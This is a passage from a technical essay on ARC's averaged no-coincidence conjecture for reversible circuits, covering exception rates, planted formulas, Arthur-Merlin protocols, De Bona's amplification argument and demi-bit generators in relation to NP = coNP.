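A commenter on ARC's forum post argued that nobody could prove that a counterexample exists. The conjecture allows any polynomial bound on certificate length, so no single circuit can refute it. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits with property P whose shortest certificates grow faster than any polynomial. Proving that a family is a counterexample would require proving that every circuit in it has the property. But that proof has a fixed length, and with small modifications it can serve as a certificate for any circuit in the family.

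The argument works for families that a fast algorithm can generate. Let V check formal proofs, and let the certificate contain the general proof, the circuit's number in the family, and a record of the computation that generates the circuit. The certificate has polynomial length, and if the axioms behind the proof are sound, V accepts only circuits with property P. The averaged conjecture requires less than this of V, so the same argument also rules out such families as counterexamples to the worst-case conjecture. The pigeonhole formulas, which are hard for resolution but not for Frege systems, are one such family.

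Neyman replied that the argument applies only to constructive proofs. One could also prove, without exhibiting a circuit, that for every V there is some circuit with property P that V doesn't accept. The proof that each error-free verifier misses infinitely many circuits if NP ≠ coNP is nonconstructive in this way.

The argument has a second gap, because a definition can pick out a family without giving a fast way to recognise its members. For example, let the *n*th circuit be the first one on 3*n* wires that has property P and that no short and fast program can print. If these circuits exist, they have property P by definition, and the proof takes one line. But a certificate must also show that C is the *n*th circuit, and the obvious way to check this goes through exponentially many programs and inputs. So the compression verifier could fail on one precisely defined family even though the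 definition doesn't provide certificates for it.

### The opposite allowance for random formulas

Complexity theorists had studied certificates for random instances before ARC did, but they usually allowed the other kind of error, where a small fraction of true statements have no certificate. Their main example is random 3-SAT. The formula has *n* variables and *m* clauses, each joining three randomly chosen variables or their negations with "or". With more than about five clauses per variable, almost all such formulas are unsatisfiable. The task is to find short certificates of unsatisfiability that exist for most of these formulas and never for a satisfiable one.

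| | V must accept | V may wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case conjecture | Every circuit with property P | Nothing |
| Averaged conjecture | Every circuit with property P | Up to 1% of random circuits |
| Refuting random 3-SAT | Most random formulas | Nothing |

Feige, Kim and Ofek proved in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas* (2006) that such certificates exist once *m* is larger than a constant times $n^{7/5}$. Their certificate combines two facts about a formula that cannot both be true if the formula is satisfiable.

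One fact is that a satisfying assignment of a random formula makes exactly two of the three entries true in only a few clauses. In all the others it makes an odd number true, either one or three. This follows from two bounds that V can compute for itself. The first is on the number of true entries. Each variable appears about as often with a negation as without, so no assignment can make many more than half of all the entries true. The second comes from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the clauses, which limits how many clauses can contain a mixture of true and false entries.

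The other fact is that in some small groups of clauses, no assignment makes the number of true entries odd in every clause. For example, (*x* or *y* or *z*) and (*x* or *y* or not *z*) differ only in their last entry, so their numbers of true entries differ by one and can't both be odd. More generally, a group is *inconsistent* if every variable appears in it an even number of times and the total number of negations is odd. Every assignment then makes an even number of entries true in at least one of the group's clauses. The certificate is a long list of inconsistent groups that don't overlap too much. If the list has more groups than the few exceptional clauses can belong to, no satisfying assignment exists.

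At the threshold, each group has about $n^{0.2}$ clauses and the list has about $n^{1.4}$ groups. V can check them in polynomial time, but Feige and colleagues' best method for finding them takes about $2^{n^{0.2}\log n}$ steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Polynomial-time refutation algorithms were known only for formulas with at least about $n^{3/2}$ clauses, and below that number most formulas have no short resolution refutations. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) uses a non-rigorous argument from statistical physics to suggest that certificates of this type exist already at 19 clauses per variable.

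These results don't make NP equal to coNP either, but the collapse proof fails at a different step, because formulas that encode another problem are usually atypical and so may have no certificate even when they are unsatisfiable. With ARC's kind of allowance, V can accept atypical instances because they are atypical, which makes them the easy ones. A circuit that threatens the averaged conjecture must have property P and yet resemble a random circuit in every way that a certificate could show.

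ARC's kind of allowance can also make a coNP-complete question easy. Unsatisfiability, for example, is rare among random 3-SAT formulas with one clause per variable. One procedure picks a variable that appears only negated or only unnegated, sets it to make all its clauses true, deletes those clauses, and repeats. On almost every random formula of this density, the procedure deletes every clause and so finds a satisfying assignment. If V runs the procedure and accepts when it stops with clauses left, V accepts every unsatisfiable formula and almost no random ones, without a certificate. Yet deciding unsatisfiability at this density is coNP-complete, because adding unused variables brings any formula with too many clauses down to it.

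A similar shortcut would settle ARC's conjecture. If a fast algorithm could find a bad input for 99% of random circuits, V could run it and accept whenever it found none. Random guessing needs about $2^n$ attempts, and no fast algorithm is known. ARC says it would want to revise the conjecture if a clever sampling-based verifier made it trivial.

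## How small the exception rate can be before the collapse returns

The 1% exception rate in ARC's conjecture is a choice, and a smaller rate ε gives a stronger conjecture. At ε = 0, the conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP. The same collapse follows once ε is too small to allow even one exception, and a slightly weaker collapse follows while ε is still well above that threshold.

### Why ARC chose 99%

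A commenter on ARC's post found the 99% figure arbitrary and had expected a statement covering every ε > 0. Neyman replied that the number was a "kind-of lazy way" to avoid such questions. Using a fixed number let ARC publish a conjecture that many theoretical computer scientists think is false, without working out how much computation the verifier needs for each ε.

He suspects that two stronger versions are also true. In one, a single verifier V has an exception rate exponentially small in *n*. In the other, there is a verifier for every fixed ε, but its running time or certificate length grows as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. His intuition is that a smaller ε lets V accept fewer circuits merely for looking non-random, so V has to check more carefully whether a circuit's structure could cause property P.

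The second version would be less demanding than it looks if V's running time could grow exponentially in 1/ε. V can always try all $2^{2n}$ relevant inputs, and about $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ runs of the circuit are enough for this when *n* is at most 1/(2ε). With ε at one in a thousand, V could settle every circuit up to *n* = 500 this way without making any mistakes, so only larger circuits would test the conjecture.

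For very small ε, it matters whether the limit covers all random circuits, as ARC printed it, or only those without property P, as De Bona prefers. Another commenter pointed out that if exactly 1% of random circuits had P, V could make no mistakes under ARC's wording, and its task would be as hard as proving NP = coNP. ARC's distribution is far from this case, but under ARC's wording ε still can't be smaller than the share of circuits with P, which is at least $70^{-n^2}$. If a share α of random circuits have P, De Bona's strengthened conjecture requires V to reject a share (1 − ε)(1 − α) of all circuits. From here on, ε has De Bona's meaning.

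### When no exception is left

At *n* = 10, ARC's random process has about $2^{21{,}300}$ equally likely outcomes. If ε is below $2^{-21{,}300}$, a single false acceptance would exceed the limit, so V can't make any. For general *n*, the number of outcomes is $2^{2n^3\log_2 n}$, up to a factor of $2^{O(n^3)}$. A verifier whose exception rate stays below one over this number is exact on circuits of ARC's shape. Any reversible circuit can be enlarged to that shape, so such a verifier would make NP equal coNP.

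This requires ε to shrink as *n* grows, because for any fixed ε the number of circuits eventually exceeds 1/ε. Even ε = $10^{-1000}$ allows exceptions from *n* = 6 onwards. So proving the averaged conjecture separately for every fixed ε still wouldn't imply NP = coNP.

### Planting a formula in a random circuit

The collapse returns well before V's allowed exception rate reaches zero. The padded circuits from the original reduction are a poor way to show this, since they consist mostly of identity gates and are so rare that V can accept them all while adding less than $2^{-6n^3}$ to its exception rate. We can make the reduction's outputs much more common by filling the circuit with random gates instead. The following argument isn't in ARC's or De Bona's posts and seems to be unpublished, so it deserves more caution than the theorems it uses.

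Let F be a formula with *s* gates, and choose *n* large enough that $s \le n/\log_2 n$. For a formula with 1,000 gates, *n* must be at least about 13,750. We build a circuit of ARC's shape in two parts.

1. The first 2*s* + 1 layers contain the reversible circuit for F, with one useful gate per layer. All the other gates in these layers are identity gates. As before, when the input ends in *n* zeros, the flag (one of the last *n* wires) ends at 1 if the assignment makes F false and at 0 otherwise, and the other last wires return to 0.
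2. In the remaining layers, the wires meet at random and the gates are random, with one restriction. Whichever gate the flag wire enters must leave the flag's bit unchanged.

If F is unsatisfiable, the flag is 1 for every input that ends in *n* zeros, and it stays 1 until the end. The output for these inputs therefore never ends in *n* zeros, so the circuit has property P whatever the random gates do.

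Suppose instead that F is satisfiable and has *k* variables. At least one assignment keeps the flag at 0, and the idle wires among the first 2*n* can take any values, so at least $2^{2n-k}$ relevant inputs do so. For each of them, the random part sets the other *n* − 1 wires to zero with probability about $2^{-(n-1)}$, so we expect at least $2^{n-k+1}$ bad inputs. This number is large because a formula with *s* gates that each read at most two wires has at most *s* + 1 variables, far fewer than *n*. At *n* = 100, *s* can be up to 15, and we expect at least $2^{85}$ bad inputs.

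The expected number can be large even when there are usually none. We need the random layers to mix well enough that the outputs for any two inputs are nearly independent. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the chance of property P by about $2^{-(n-k+1)}$. The earlier argument about marks, which follows two runs of the same circuit, should carry over for large *n*. While the flag is 0, the gate on its wire acts as a uniformly random bijection on the other two wires, so it spreads marks in almost the same way as the other gates.

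### How common the planted circuits are

To find the share of random circuits that contain F in this way, we multiply the chances of all the choices we prescribed. In each of the first 2*s* + 1 layers, all *n* gates are prescribed, which has a chance of $40320^{-n}$, or about $2^{-15.3n}$. The useful gate must also receive the right three wires, but this costs only a factor of order *n*². In the remaining layers, each gate on the flag wire leaves the flag's bit alone with chance 1/70. Ignoring the factors for the wires, the share is at least

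$$2^{-15.3\,n(2s+1)}\cdot 70^{-n^2}.$$

Since *s* is at most $n/\log_2 n$, the first factor has an exponent of about $31n^2/\log_2 n$, which is eventually small compared with *n*². The second factor is $2^{-6.13n^2}$. So the share is at least $2^{-cn^2}$ for some constant *c*, which can be close to 6.13 when *n* is very large. At *n* = 100, the exact count gives about $2^{-109{,}000}$, so *c* is about 11.

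Now suppose that V's exception rate is at most a quarter of this share. Even if all of V's false acceptances were planted circuits for the same satisfiable formula F, they would make up at most a quarter of those circuits. So if we plant F and choose the rest of the circuit at random, V has a certificate to accept in every case when F is unsatisfiable, but in only slightly more than a quarter of cases when F is satisfiable. (The slight excess comes from circuits that have P by luck.)

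### A protocol with random bits

This doesn't quite put unsatisfiability in NP, because the checker has to choose the gates at random before the prover chooses a certificate. If the certificate could include the choice of gates, the prover could pick one of the circuits that fool V.

Babai and Moran (1988) study proofs of this kind as a game between Arthur, who makes random moves and can only do polynomial-time checks, and Merlin, an untrusted player with unlimited computing power. In the class AM, Arthur sends a random string, Merlin replies, and a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether Merlin has won. If the claim is true, Merlin must be able to win with probability above 2/3. If it is false, his probability of winning must be below 1/3 however he plays.

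The planted circuits give a game for the claim "F is unsatisfiable". Arthur sends the random bits for the second part of the circuit. Both players can then construct C, Merlin replies with a certificate, and V checks it. Merlin always wins if F is unsatisfiable, and wins with probability barely more than a quarter if F is satisfiable. Unsatisfiability would therefore be in AM, and so would every other problem in coNP.

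AM may be slightly larger than NP. For example, Babai and Moran show that it contains the problem of deciding whether two networks are *not* isomorphic, which nobody has shown to be in NP. But AM is unlikely to contain all of coNP, because Zachos, Boppana and Håstad proved in *Does co-NP have short interactive proofs?* (1987) that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

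Babai and Moran's short proof starts with a question of the form "is there a *y* such that for all *z* some easily checked relation holds?" Merlin can name *y*, and the remaining claim is in coNP. If coNP is contained in AM, Merlin can prove this claim by replying to random bits from Arthur. This game has three moves (Merlin, Arthur, Merlin), but two are enough. If the players repeat the last two moves many times in parallel, Merlin's chance of cheating becomes so small that, for most of Arthur's random strings, no *y* lets him cheat. Arthur can then move first, and Merlin can send *y* together with his reply, so questions of this form are also in AM. Babai and Moran show that every question in AM can be written with the two quantifiers in the opposite order. This makes the two kinds of question equivalent, and the higher levels collapse onto them.

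Most theorists also reject this collapse, though it is a weaker consequence than NP = coNP. The two may be equivalent, because AM equals NP under plausible assumptions about the minimum size of circuits for certain problems. The random bits would then be unnecessary, and the existence of the game would imply NP = coNP.

### The gap above the planting threshold

For *n* = 100, the exception rates compare as follows.

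| Exception rate | Value at *n* = 100 | Consequence if one V achieves it for all *n* |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's 1% | $10^{-2}$ | No known collapse |
| Exponentially small in *n*, for example $2^{-n}$ | about $10^{-30}$ | No known collapse |
| Just below the share of planted circuits, $2^{-cn^2}$ | about $10^{-33{,}000}$ | The polynomial hierarchy collapses |
| Below the probability of any single circuit | about $10^{-8{,}400{,}000}$ | NP = coNP |

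Neyman's suggestion of an exponentially small rate escapes the planting argument by a wide margin. At that rate, V can simply accept every circuit in which some wire's bit passes unchanged through more than half of the layers. There are 3*n* wires and fewer than $2^{n^2}$ ways to choose the layers, so the share of such circuits is at most

$$3n\cdot 2^{n^2}\cdot 70^{-n^2/2},$$

which is below $2^{-2n^2}$ for large *n*. All the planted circuits pass this test, whether or not their formula is satisfiable, so V's answers on them reveal nothing about F.

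A cleverer planting could raise the threshold a little by letting the flag's bit move to other wires and flip along the way, as long as it ends with the right value. Each gate then preserves the bit with probability 6/70 instead of 1/70. For very large *n*, this raises the share of planted circuits to about $2^{-3.5n^2}$.

But planted circuits can't be more common than circuits with property P, because every planted circuit has P when F is unsatisfiable. For circuits built by adding one random gate at a time, the share with P is at most $2^{-n^2}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. If ARC's layered circuits behave the same way, planting a formula this way can never show that an exception rate of $2^{-n}$ would still make NP equal coNP.

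### De Bona's method of reducing the exception rate

The thresholds would matter more if we could turn a verifier with ε = 1% into one with a much smaller ε. We can easily reduce the error of an algorithm that uses random bits by running it many times and taking a majority vote. That doesn't work here because the randomness is in the choice of circuit, so if V falsely accepts C once, it will do so every time.

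*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proposes running V on C and also on a second circuit derived from C. Let B be the set of circuits that V falsely accepts. B is in NP because two short strings together prove that C is in B: an input showing that C lacks property P, and a string that makes V accept C.

Deciding whether a circuit C lacks property P is NP-complete, because deciding whether C has P is coNP-complete. So there is a polynomial-time reduction *f* that turns any circuit C into a circuit *f*(C) that lacks P exactly when C is in B. The new verifier, $V_1$, takes two certificates and accepts C only if V accepts both C and *f*(C).

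| Circuit C | V on C | *f*(C) | V on *f*(C) | $V_1$ on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has P | Accepts | Has P | Accepts | Accepts |
| Lacks P, and V rejects it | Rejects | Has P | Accepts | Rejects |
| Lacks P, but V accepts it | Accepts | Lacks P | Accepts or rejects | Rejects if V rejects *f*(C) |

$V_1$ still accepts every circuit C with property P. Such a C isn't in B, so *f*(C) also has P and V must accept it. $V_1$ makes no new mistakes, since it accepts only circuits that V accepts. In the last row, it corrects some of V's mistakes if V rejects *f*(C) for some C in B.

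Nothing so far guarantees that V ever does so. De Bona therefore adds an assumption, which he calls *Reduction-Regularity*. Let L be any NP set of circuits that all lack P and make up at most 1% of the random circuits lacking P. He assumes that some reduction *f* from L to the question "does C lack P?" maps at least a fraction δ of the circuits in L to circuits outside L. The constant δ can be small, but it must be positive and the same for every L.

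With L = B, the assumption implies that V rejects *f*(C) for at least a share δ of its false acceptances. $V_1$ then has an exception rate of at most (1 − δ) × 1%. We can now treat $V_1$ as the starting point, find a new reduction for its false acceptances, and construct $V_2$. After *m* rounds, the exception rate is at most

$$\varepsilon_m \le 0.01\,(1-\delta)^m.$$

If δ = 0.1, the rate falls from 1% to 0.9%, then to 0.81%, and so on. It takes 88 rounds to get below one in a million, because $0.9^{88}$ is the first power of 0.9 below one in ten thousand.

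### What the rounds cost

Each round makes the verifier slower, because it has to run the previous verifier on *f*(C), which can be much larger than C. If the reduction takes quadratic time, *f*(C) can have length about $|C|^2$. A verifier that took $|C|^5$ steps before the round can take $|C|^{10}$ steps after it. The exponent doubles every round, so 88 rounds multiply it by $2^{88}$, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

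The number of rounds depends heavily on δ. The following table assumes quadratic-time reductions and a target of one in a million.

| δ | Rounds needed | Factor by which the exponent grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 0.1 | 88 | about 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.01 | 917 | about 10²⁷⁶ |

The first row applies if V rejects *f*(C) as often as it rejects a random circuit without P, which is at least 99% of the time. Two rounds would then be enough, and the overhead would be modest.

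For any fixed ε, the exponent is constant, however large, so the verifier still runs in polynomial time. In practice, trying every input would be faster. With δ = 0.1, brute force takes fewer steps than the 88-round verifier's bound until *n* exceeds about 10²⁸.

De Bona describes the running time as exponential in 1/ε. With quadratic reductions and δ = 0.1, it grows even faster, because the exponent grows like $(1/ε)^{6.6}$. Even if the reductions took linear time and the exponent stayed fixed, the number of runs of V would double each round, because $V_2$ runs $V_1$ twice and $V_1$ runs V twice. After 88 rounds, the verifier would need $2^{88}$ runs of V.

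These figures also assume that every round's reduction takes quadratic time, and De Bona notes in a footnote that a fixed bound of this kind may be a strong assumption. His concern seems justified, because the standard way to build *f* is to write a formula that describes V's whole run on C and then turn it into a circuit, so *f*(C) has at least about as many gates as V takes steps. If V takes $|C|^e$ steps, running it on *f*(C) can take $(|C|^e)^e = |C|^{e^2}$ steps, so the exponent is squared every round instead of doubled. If it started at 2, it would be 4 after one round, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four.

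### Whether a reduction can escape the verifier

The rounds' resource use matters only if they achieve something. If V accepts every circuit that *f* produces, the first round achieves nothing, because $V_1$ accepts exactly the same circuits as V. As shown earlier, a verifier can include a rule that accepts all outputs of a given reduction while adding almost no exceptions.

De Bona acknowledges this difficulty and suggests experiments to test the assumption. He also notes that the iteration still works if infinitely many rounds, not necessarily all, remove a share δ of the remaining exceptions, although his bounds on the resources required then no longer hold.

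The assumption also has an advantage over the rule, because it lets us choose *f* after seeing V. If V accepts all the outputs of *f*, we can look for another reduction whose outputs V wasn't designed to accept. To refute the assumption, V would need a rule that covers all suitable reductions.

The compression verifier, which accepts any circuit that a slightly shorter program can print within $|C|^{10}$ steps, comes close to having one. Nobody knows whether it satisfies the averaged conjecture, but suppose it does. If *f*(C) is noticeably longer than C, a program containing C and the instructions for *f* is short enough to certify *f*(C), so V accepts *f*(C) as long as *f* takes at most $|f(C)|^{10}$ steps.

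The standard reductions easily meet this condition. They mostly write down a long record of V's run, so their output is nearly as long as the computation that produced it. With such reductions, De Bona's method removes none of this verifier's exceptions in any round.

A reduction could escape only by computing for a very long time and producing a short output, or by producing outputs no longer than the circuits it starts from. Padding the output with filler from a slow computation wouldn't be enough, because a certificate can list the filler directly if the rest of the circuit is compressible. Reduction-Regularity requires such an escape for a fixed share of the exceptions, and De Bona gives no example of a reduction that achieves it. This makes the assumption much more questionable than the intuition that *f*(C) should look like an ordinary circuit suggests, though it doesn't refute the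 assumption.

### The replies from ARC

Hilton found the conclusion plausible, provided that the resources required grow exponentially in 1/ε. He said that if De Bona could prove it without extra assumptions, it wouldn't much reduce his confidence in the no-coincidence principle. He didn't see why Reduction-Regularity should be true, but said he might need to think about it more. De Bona had expected the strengthened version to make people doubt the original conjecture somewhat, but couldn't say how much.

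In his answer, De Bona described an older version of his argument that makes a stronger assumption but needs much less computation. Each round checks the new circuit $f_i(C)$ with the *original* verifier V instead of the latest one. The assumption is that V rejects $f_i(C)$ for at least a fraction δ of the remaining exceptions. After *m* rounds, the final verifier runs V only *m* + 1 times, once on C and once on each of the *m* derived circuits. If the same polynomial bounds the running time of every reduction, the total running time grows in proportion to *m*, and so to log(1/ε).

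Neyman pointed out that this would make the averaged conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so log(1/ε) is only polynomially large even when ε is small enough to rule out every exception and make V exact. At *n* = 10 and δ = 0.1, this would take about 140,000 rounds. Neyman thinks the two statements are unlikely to be equivalent in a way that is fairly easy to show, which counts against either the stronger assumption or the claim that reducing ε takes so little computation.

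The planting argument reaches a similar conclusion with fewer rounds. At *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1, removing every exception takes about 183 million rounds, but about 720,000 are enough to bring the exception rate below the share of planted circuits. Both counts are polynomial in *n*, so if the work required grew only with log(1/ε), the polynomial hierarchy would collapse well before V became exact.

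De Bona agreed that the verifier's short running time depends on the optimistic assumption that later reductions are no slower than earlier ones. Each reduction has to describe the latest verifier's exceptions, even if the check itself uses only the original V. With the standard construction, the reductions therefore become slower as the verifier does. De Bona calculated that if the reductions' running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds, the verifier's running time is again exponential in 1/ε.

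When the number of rounds grows with *n*, the verifier also needs a single program that can carry out all the reductions, a requirement that neither of them mentions. The assumption is only that each reduction exists. The verifier can't take the reductions from the certificate unchecked, because a false reduction that sends every circuit to one with property P would make every check succeed.

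## Whether another argument could derive the collapse from the averaged conjecture

Nobody has derived NP = coNP, or any other collapse, from the averaged conjecture at an exception rate of 1%. The planting argument fails at this rate because planted circuits are so rare that V can falsely accept all of them. A reduction that hides formulas in more ordinary circuits might work, but it would have to satisfy conditions that rule out most of the obvious candidates.

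### What the reduction would have to do

Let R be a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a formula F and a string *r* of random bits and builds a circuit R(F, *r*) of ARC's shape. We want R to have two properties.

1. If F is unsatisfiable, R(F, *r*) has property P for every *r*.
2. If F is satisfiable, V accepts R(F, *r*) for at most half of all *r*.

Arthur and Merlin could then play the same game as with planted circuits, with Arthur sending *r*. If F is satisfiable, Merlin wins at most half the time, and at most a quarter of the time if he must win two games at once. Unsatisfiability would therefore be in AM, so the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

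For circuits without property P, the conjecture guarantees only that V accepts at most 1% of the random ones. So any proof of the second condition has to rely on R's outputs resembling random circuits.

### Outputs that overlap with random circuits

The simplest way to guarantee the second condition is by counting. Suppose that when F is satisfiable, R produces no circuit more than 50 times as often as ARC's random process does. Since V accepts at most 1% of random circuits, it then accepts at most 50% of R's outputs. The outputs could be far from uniformly distributed, for example spread evenly over just 2% of all circuits.

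However, an R of this kind would collapse the hierarchy even without V. Arthur secretly tosses a coin and sends Merlin a circuit R(F, *r*) on heads or a random circuit on tails. Merlin has to say which kind he received.

If F is unsatisfiable, Merlin checks whether the circuit has property P and answers "heads" if it does. He errs only when Arthur's random circuit has the property, which happens with probability at most about $2^{-n}$. If F is satisfiable, Merlin's best strategy is to name the more likely source. But the random process is always at least a fiftieth as likely as R to have produced the circuit, so he errs at least 1% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, he almost certainly makes no mistakes if F is unsatisfiable and *n* is large, but if F is satisfiable, his chance of making none is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100,000.

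AM requires Arthur to show his random bits, but here he hides them. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that hiding them makes no difference for games with a fixed number of messages, so unsatisfiability would again be in AM. The same trick can show that two networks are not isomorphic. Arthur picks one of them at random and randomly relabels it, and Merlin has to say which one Arthur picked.

R would put satisfiability in *statistical zero knowledge*, the class of questions for which a prover can convince a checker of a "yes" answer while revealing essentially nothing else. This is because R translates satisfiability into a complete problem for the class, the problem of deciding whether two random processes have nearly the same outputs or barely overlapping ones. Every question in the class is in AM, and so is its complement, so the hierarchy would collapse.

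So unless the hierarchy collapses anyway, any R that satisfies the first condition must, for infinitely many satisfiable formulas, have outputs that barely overlap with typical random circuits. An observer with unlimited computing power could tell R's outputs from random circuits. If V can't, it must be because V has too little time, even with the best possible certificate.

### Generators that resist certificates

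In cryptography, a *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one, although an algorithm with unlimited time can. If the seed has *n* bits and the output has 2*n*, at most one in every $2^n$ strings of length 2*n* is an output.

Certificates break every such generator. V can take the seed as the certificate, run the generator on it, and accept if the output matches the input string. V then accepts every output of the generator and almost no random strings. The rule that accepts all the outputs of a given reduction works the same way, with F and *r* as the seed.

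In 1997, Steven Rudich found definitions of security that this attack doesn't violate. Tzameret and Zhang (2023), in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, restate them and develop the theory. The attacker D is a *nondeterministic* circuit, which means that, like V, it accepts a string if some certificate makes it accept. For a generator *g* and an attacker of size *s*, there are two ways to succeed:

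- D breaks *g* as a generator of **super-bits** if the share of random strings it accepts exceeds the share of generated strings it accepts by at least 1/*s*.
- D breaks *g* as a generator of **demi-bits** if it accepts at least a share 1/*s* of random strings and no generated string at all.

In both cases D has to certify that a string is random, and knowing a seed doesn't help with that. The generator is secure if, for some constant *c* > 0, every successful attacker has size at least $2^{n^c}$. An attacker on demi-bits must make no mistakes on generated strings, so demi-bits are harder to break, and their existence is a weaker assumption. Nobody has proved that either kind exists. Rudich proposed a generator of super-bits based on the subset sum problem (finding numbers in a given list that add up to a target).

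These definitions work in the opposite direction from the one we need. V accepts the unusual circuits and rejects most random ones, so we would have to stop it from accepting R's outputs much more often than random circuits. Demi-bits don't prevent this. If we instead accept a circuit exactly when V rejects it with every certificate, the errors do match those of an attacker on demi-bits, but acceptance now requires every certificate to fail, whereas V needed only one to succeed.

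| | Accepts | Never accepts | Accepts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker on demi-bits | At least a share 1/*s* of random strings | Generated strings | Some certificate works |
| V turned round | At least 99% of random circuits | Circuits with property P | Every certificate fails |

Demi-bits are secure against NP-type tests, but the complement of V is a coNP-type test. No generator with short seeds can resist every coNP-type test that has time to run the generator, because checking that no seed produces a given string is such a test.

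### What demi-bits do imply

If demi-bits exist, the worst-case conjecture is false, because that conjecture implies NP = coNP. If NP = coNP, there are short certificates for the statement that no seed produces a given string. An attacker that checks these certificates accepts every string outside the generator's range, which is at least half of all strings, and never accepts a generated one. This attacker breaks the generator, so demi-bits can exist only if NP ≠ coNP.

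*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025) derives more from demi-bits generators that stretch *n* bits to 10*n*. One result is about *range avoidance*, the task of finding a string that a given circuit with more output bits than input bits never outputs. If these generators exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the task on every circuit, even with certificates, even though a random string is a correct answer at least half the time. The hard circuits consist of the demi-bits generator followed by a suitable hash function.

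They also show that for every propositional proof system there would be circuits G for which the system has no short proof of any true statement "G never outputs *y*". The reduction from formulas turns each of these statements into a reversible circuit that has property P, but the system has no short proof that it does. The averaged conjecture could still hold, because V can recognise the reduction's circuits and accept them all, including those for strings *y* that G does output.

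The assumption's plausibility depends partly on the stretch. Tzameret and Zhang proved that a generator that adds one demi-bit can be turned into one that adds $n^c$ bits, for any fixed *c* below 1. Before that, nobody knew whether it could be turned into one that adds even two. Ren and colleagues need 9*n* extra bits, so they have to assume the larger stretch directly. They support this assumption with candidate generators, including Goldreich's generator and others based on the difficulty of solving noisy linear equations.

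### Reductions that take longer than the verifier

V can rerun R only if it has enough time. Since we may choose R after seeing V, we could make R take slightly more steps than V does. The Arthur-Merlin game would still run in polynomial time, but V could no longer check a seed by running R.

Tzameret and Zhang make the corresponding distinction for generators. In cryptography, the attacker has enough time to run the generator. Complexity theorists also study generators that take longer to run than the attacker has. These can resist attackers with certificates even under the ordinary definition, which limits the difference in either direction. Such constructions are a main reason to believe that AM = NP.

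These generators only have to produce strings that look random. R also has to give its circuit property P whenever F is unsatisfiable, without determining whether F is unsatisfiable. In the planted circuits, one wire carries the value of the formula to the end, and V can identify that wire. A successful R would need to produce circuits that carry the value in a way no short certificate can reveal. Nobody has proposed a way to do this, but the two arguments above don't rule it out.

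A faster R might also avoid this problem in one narrow case. Its outputs for each formula could be rare while the outputs for all formulas together make up more than 1% of circuits, so that V can't accept them all. However, V could still accept the outputs for one small group of formulas without exceeding 1%, and that group might contain all the hard ones. To rule this out, we would need a way to turn an arbitrary formula into a typical one.

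### Barriers between worst-case and average-case problems

Theorists have looked for such methods in a more general setting. A *worst-case to average-case reduction* uses any algorithm that solves most instances of one problem to solve every instance of another. In 1993, Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow proved that a simple kind of reduction can't do this for NP-complete problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Reductions of this kind are *non-adaptive*, meaning that all the questions put to the algorithm are fixed before any is answered. Each question on its own looks like a random instance.

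Their proof also uses a game between Arthur and Merlin. To check that F is unsatisfiable, Arthur runs the reduction on F many times and sends Merlin all the questions. Merlin marks those whose answer is "yes" and supplies a certificate for each. Because every mark needs a certificate, he can't mark a question whose answer is "no", but he could leave one unmarked when its answer is "yes".

To limit this, we tell Arthur in advance what share of random instances have the answer "yes". If the share is 30% and there are 10,000 independent questions, about 3,000 should have the answer "yes", with a standard deviation of about 46. If Arthur demands 2,850 certificates, Merlin can almost never hide more than about 300 "yes" answers. With enough runs, most runs contain no hidden answer, and Arthur can take the majority result.

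Arthur needs this share for every input length, so the game puts coNP in *NP/poly* (NP with a hint that depends only on the input's length) rather than in AM. Having coNP in NP/poly would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level.

Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan (2006) removed the condition that each question looks like a random instance. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states their result formally. If a non-adaptive reduction solves an NP-hard problem given any algorithm that errs on at most a $1/n^c$ share of the inputs to some NP problem, then coNP is contained in NP/poly. The theorem extends from uniformly random inputs to any distribution that can be sampled in polynomial time, including ARC's.

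The theorem leaves open whether some non-adaptive reduction could derive a collapse from the averaged conjecture. For the NP problem "does C *lack* property P?" on ARC's random circuits, an algorithm that always answers "yes" is wrong on at most about one circuit in $2^n$, so it counts as an excellent average-case algorithm. A reduction of the kind in the theorem would have to work with this algorithm too, and since the algorithm always gives the same answer, the reduction would solve an NP-hard problem by itself.

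V is useful only because it never rejects a circuit with property P, however rare such circuits are. An average-case algorithm has no such guarantee. V also works with certificates, so Merlin can prove that V accepts a circuit but not that it rejects one. Because of these differences, the theorems are evidence only by analogy. In both settings, the existence of a natural type of reduction would collapse the hierarchy, even without the algorithm the reduction was meant to use.

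The survey *Average-Case Complexity* also points out that the theorem does not rule out reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or reductions that use the algorithm's code instead of only its answers. De Bona's method of lowering the exception rate is of the second type, since each of his reductions encodes the verifier's computation. Even a version of the theorem for verifiers might therefore not apply to his method.

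### Which combinations are possible

NP = coNP implies the averaged conjecture. Under ARC's wording, this implication holds because property P is rare. Whether the converse holds is open, so three cases remain possible.

| | Averaged conjecture true | Averaged conjecture false |
|---|---|---|
| **NP = coNP** | Possible, but most theorists doubt it | Impossible |
| **NP ≠ coNP** | What ARC believes | What De Bona leans towards |

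A proof that the averaged conjecture implies NP = coNP would rule out ARC's case. Proving that the implication fails would be much harder, because it would require proving both the averaged conjecture and NP ≠ coNP, which itself implies P ≠ NP. For now, the most we can hope for is to show that particular methods of proving the implication don't work.

Refuting the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, so a refutation is unlikely soon. This is little evidence about whether the conjecture is true, because a difficult proof of P ≠ NP may well exist.

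### Why the conjecture may be unprovable

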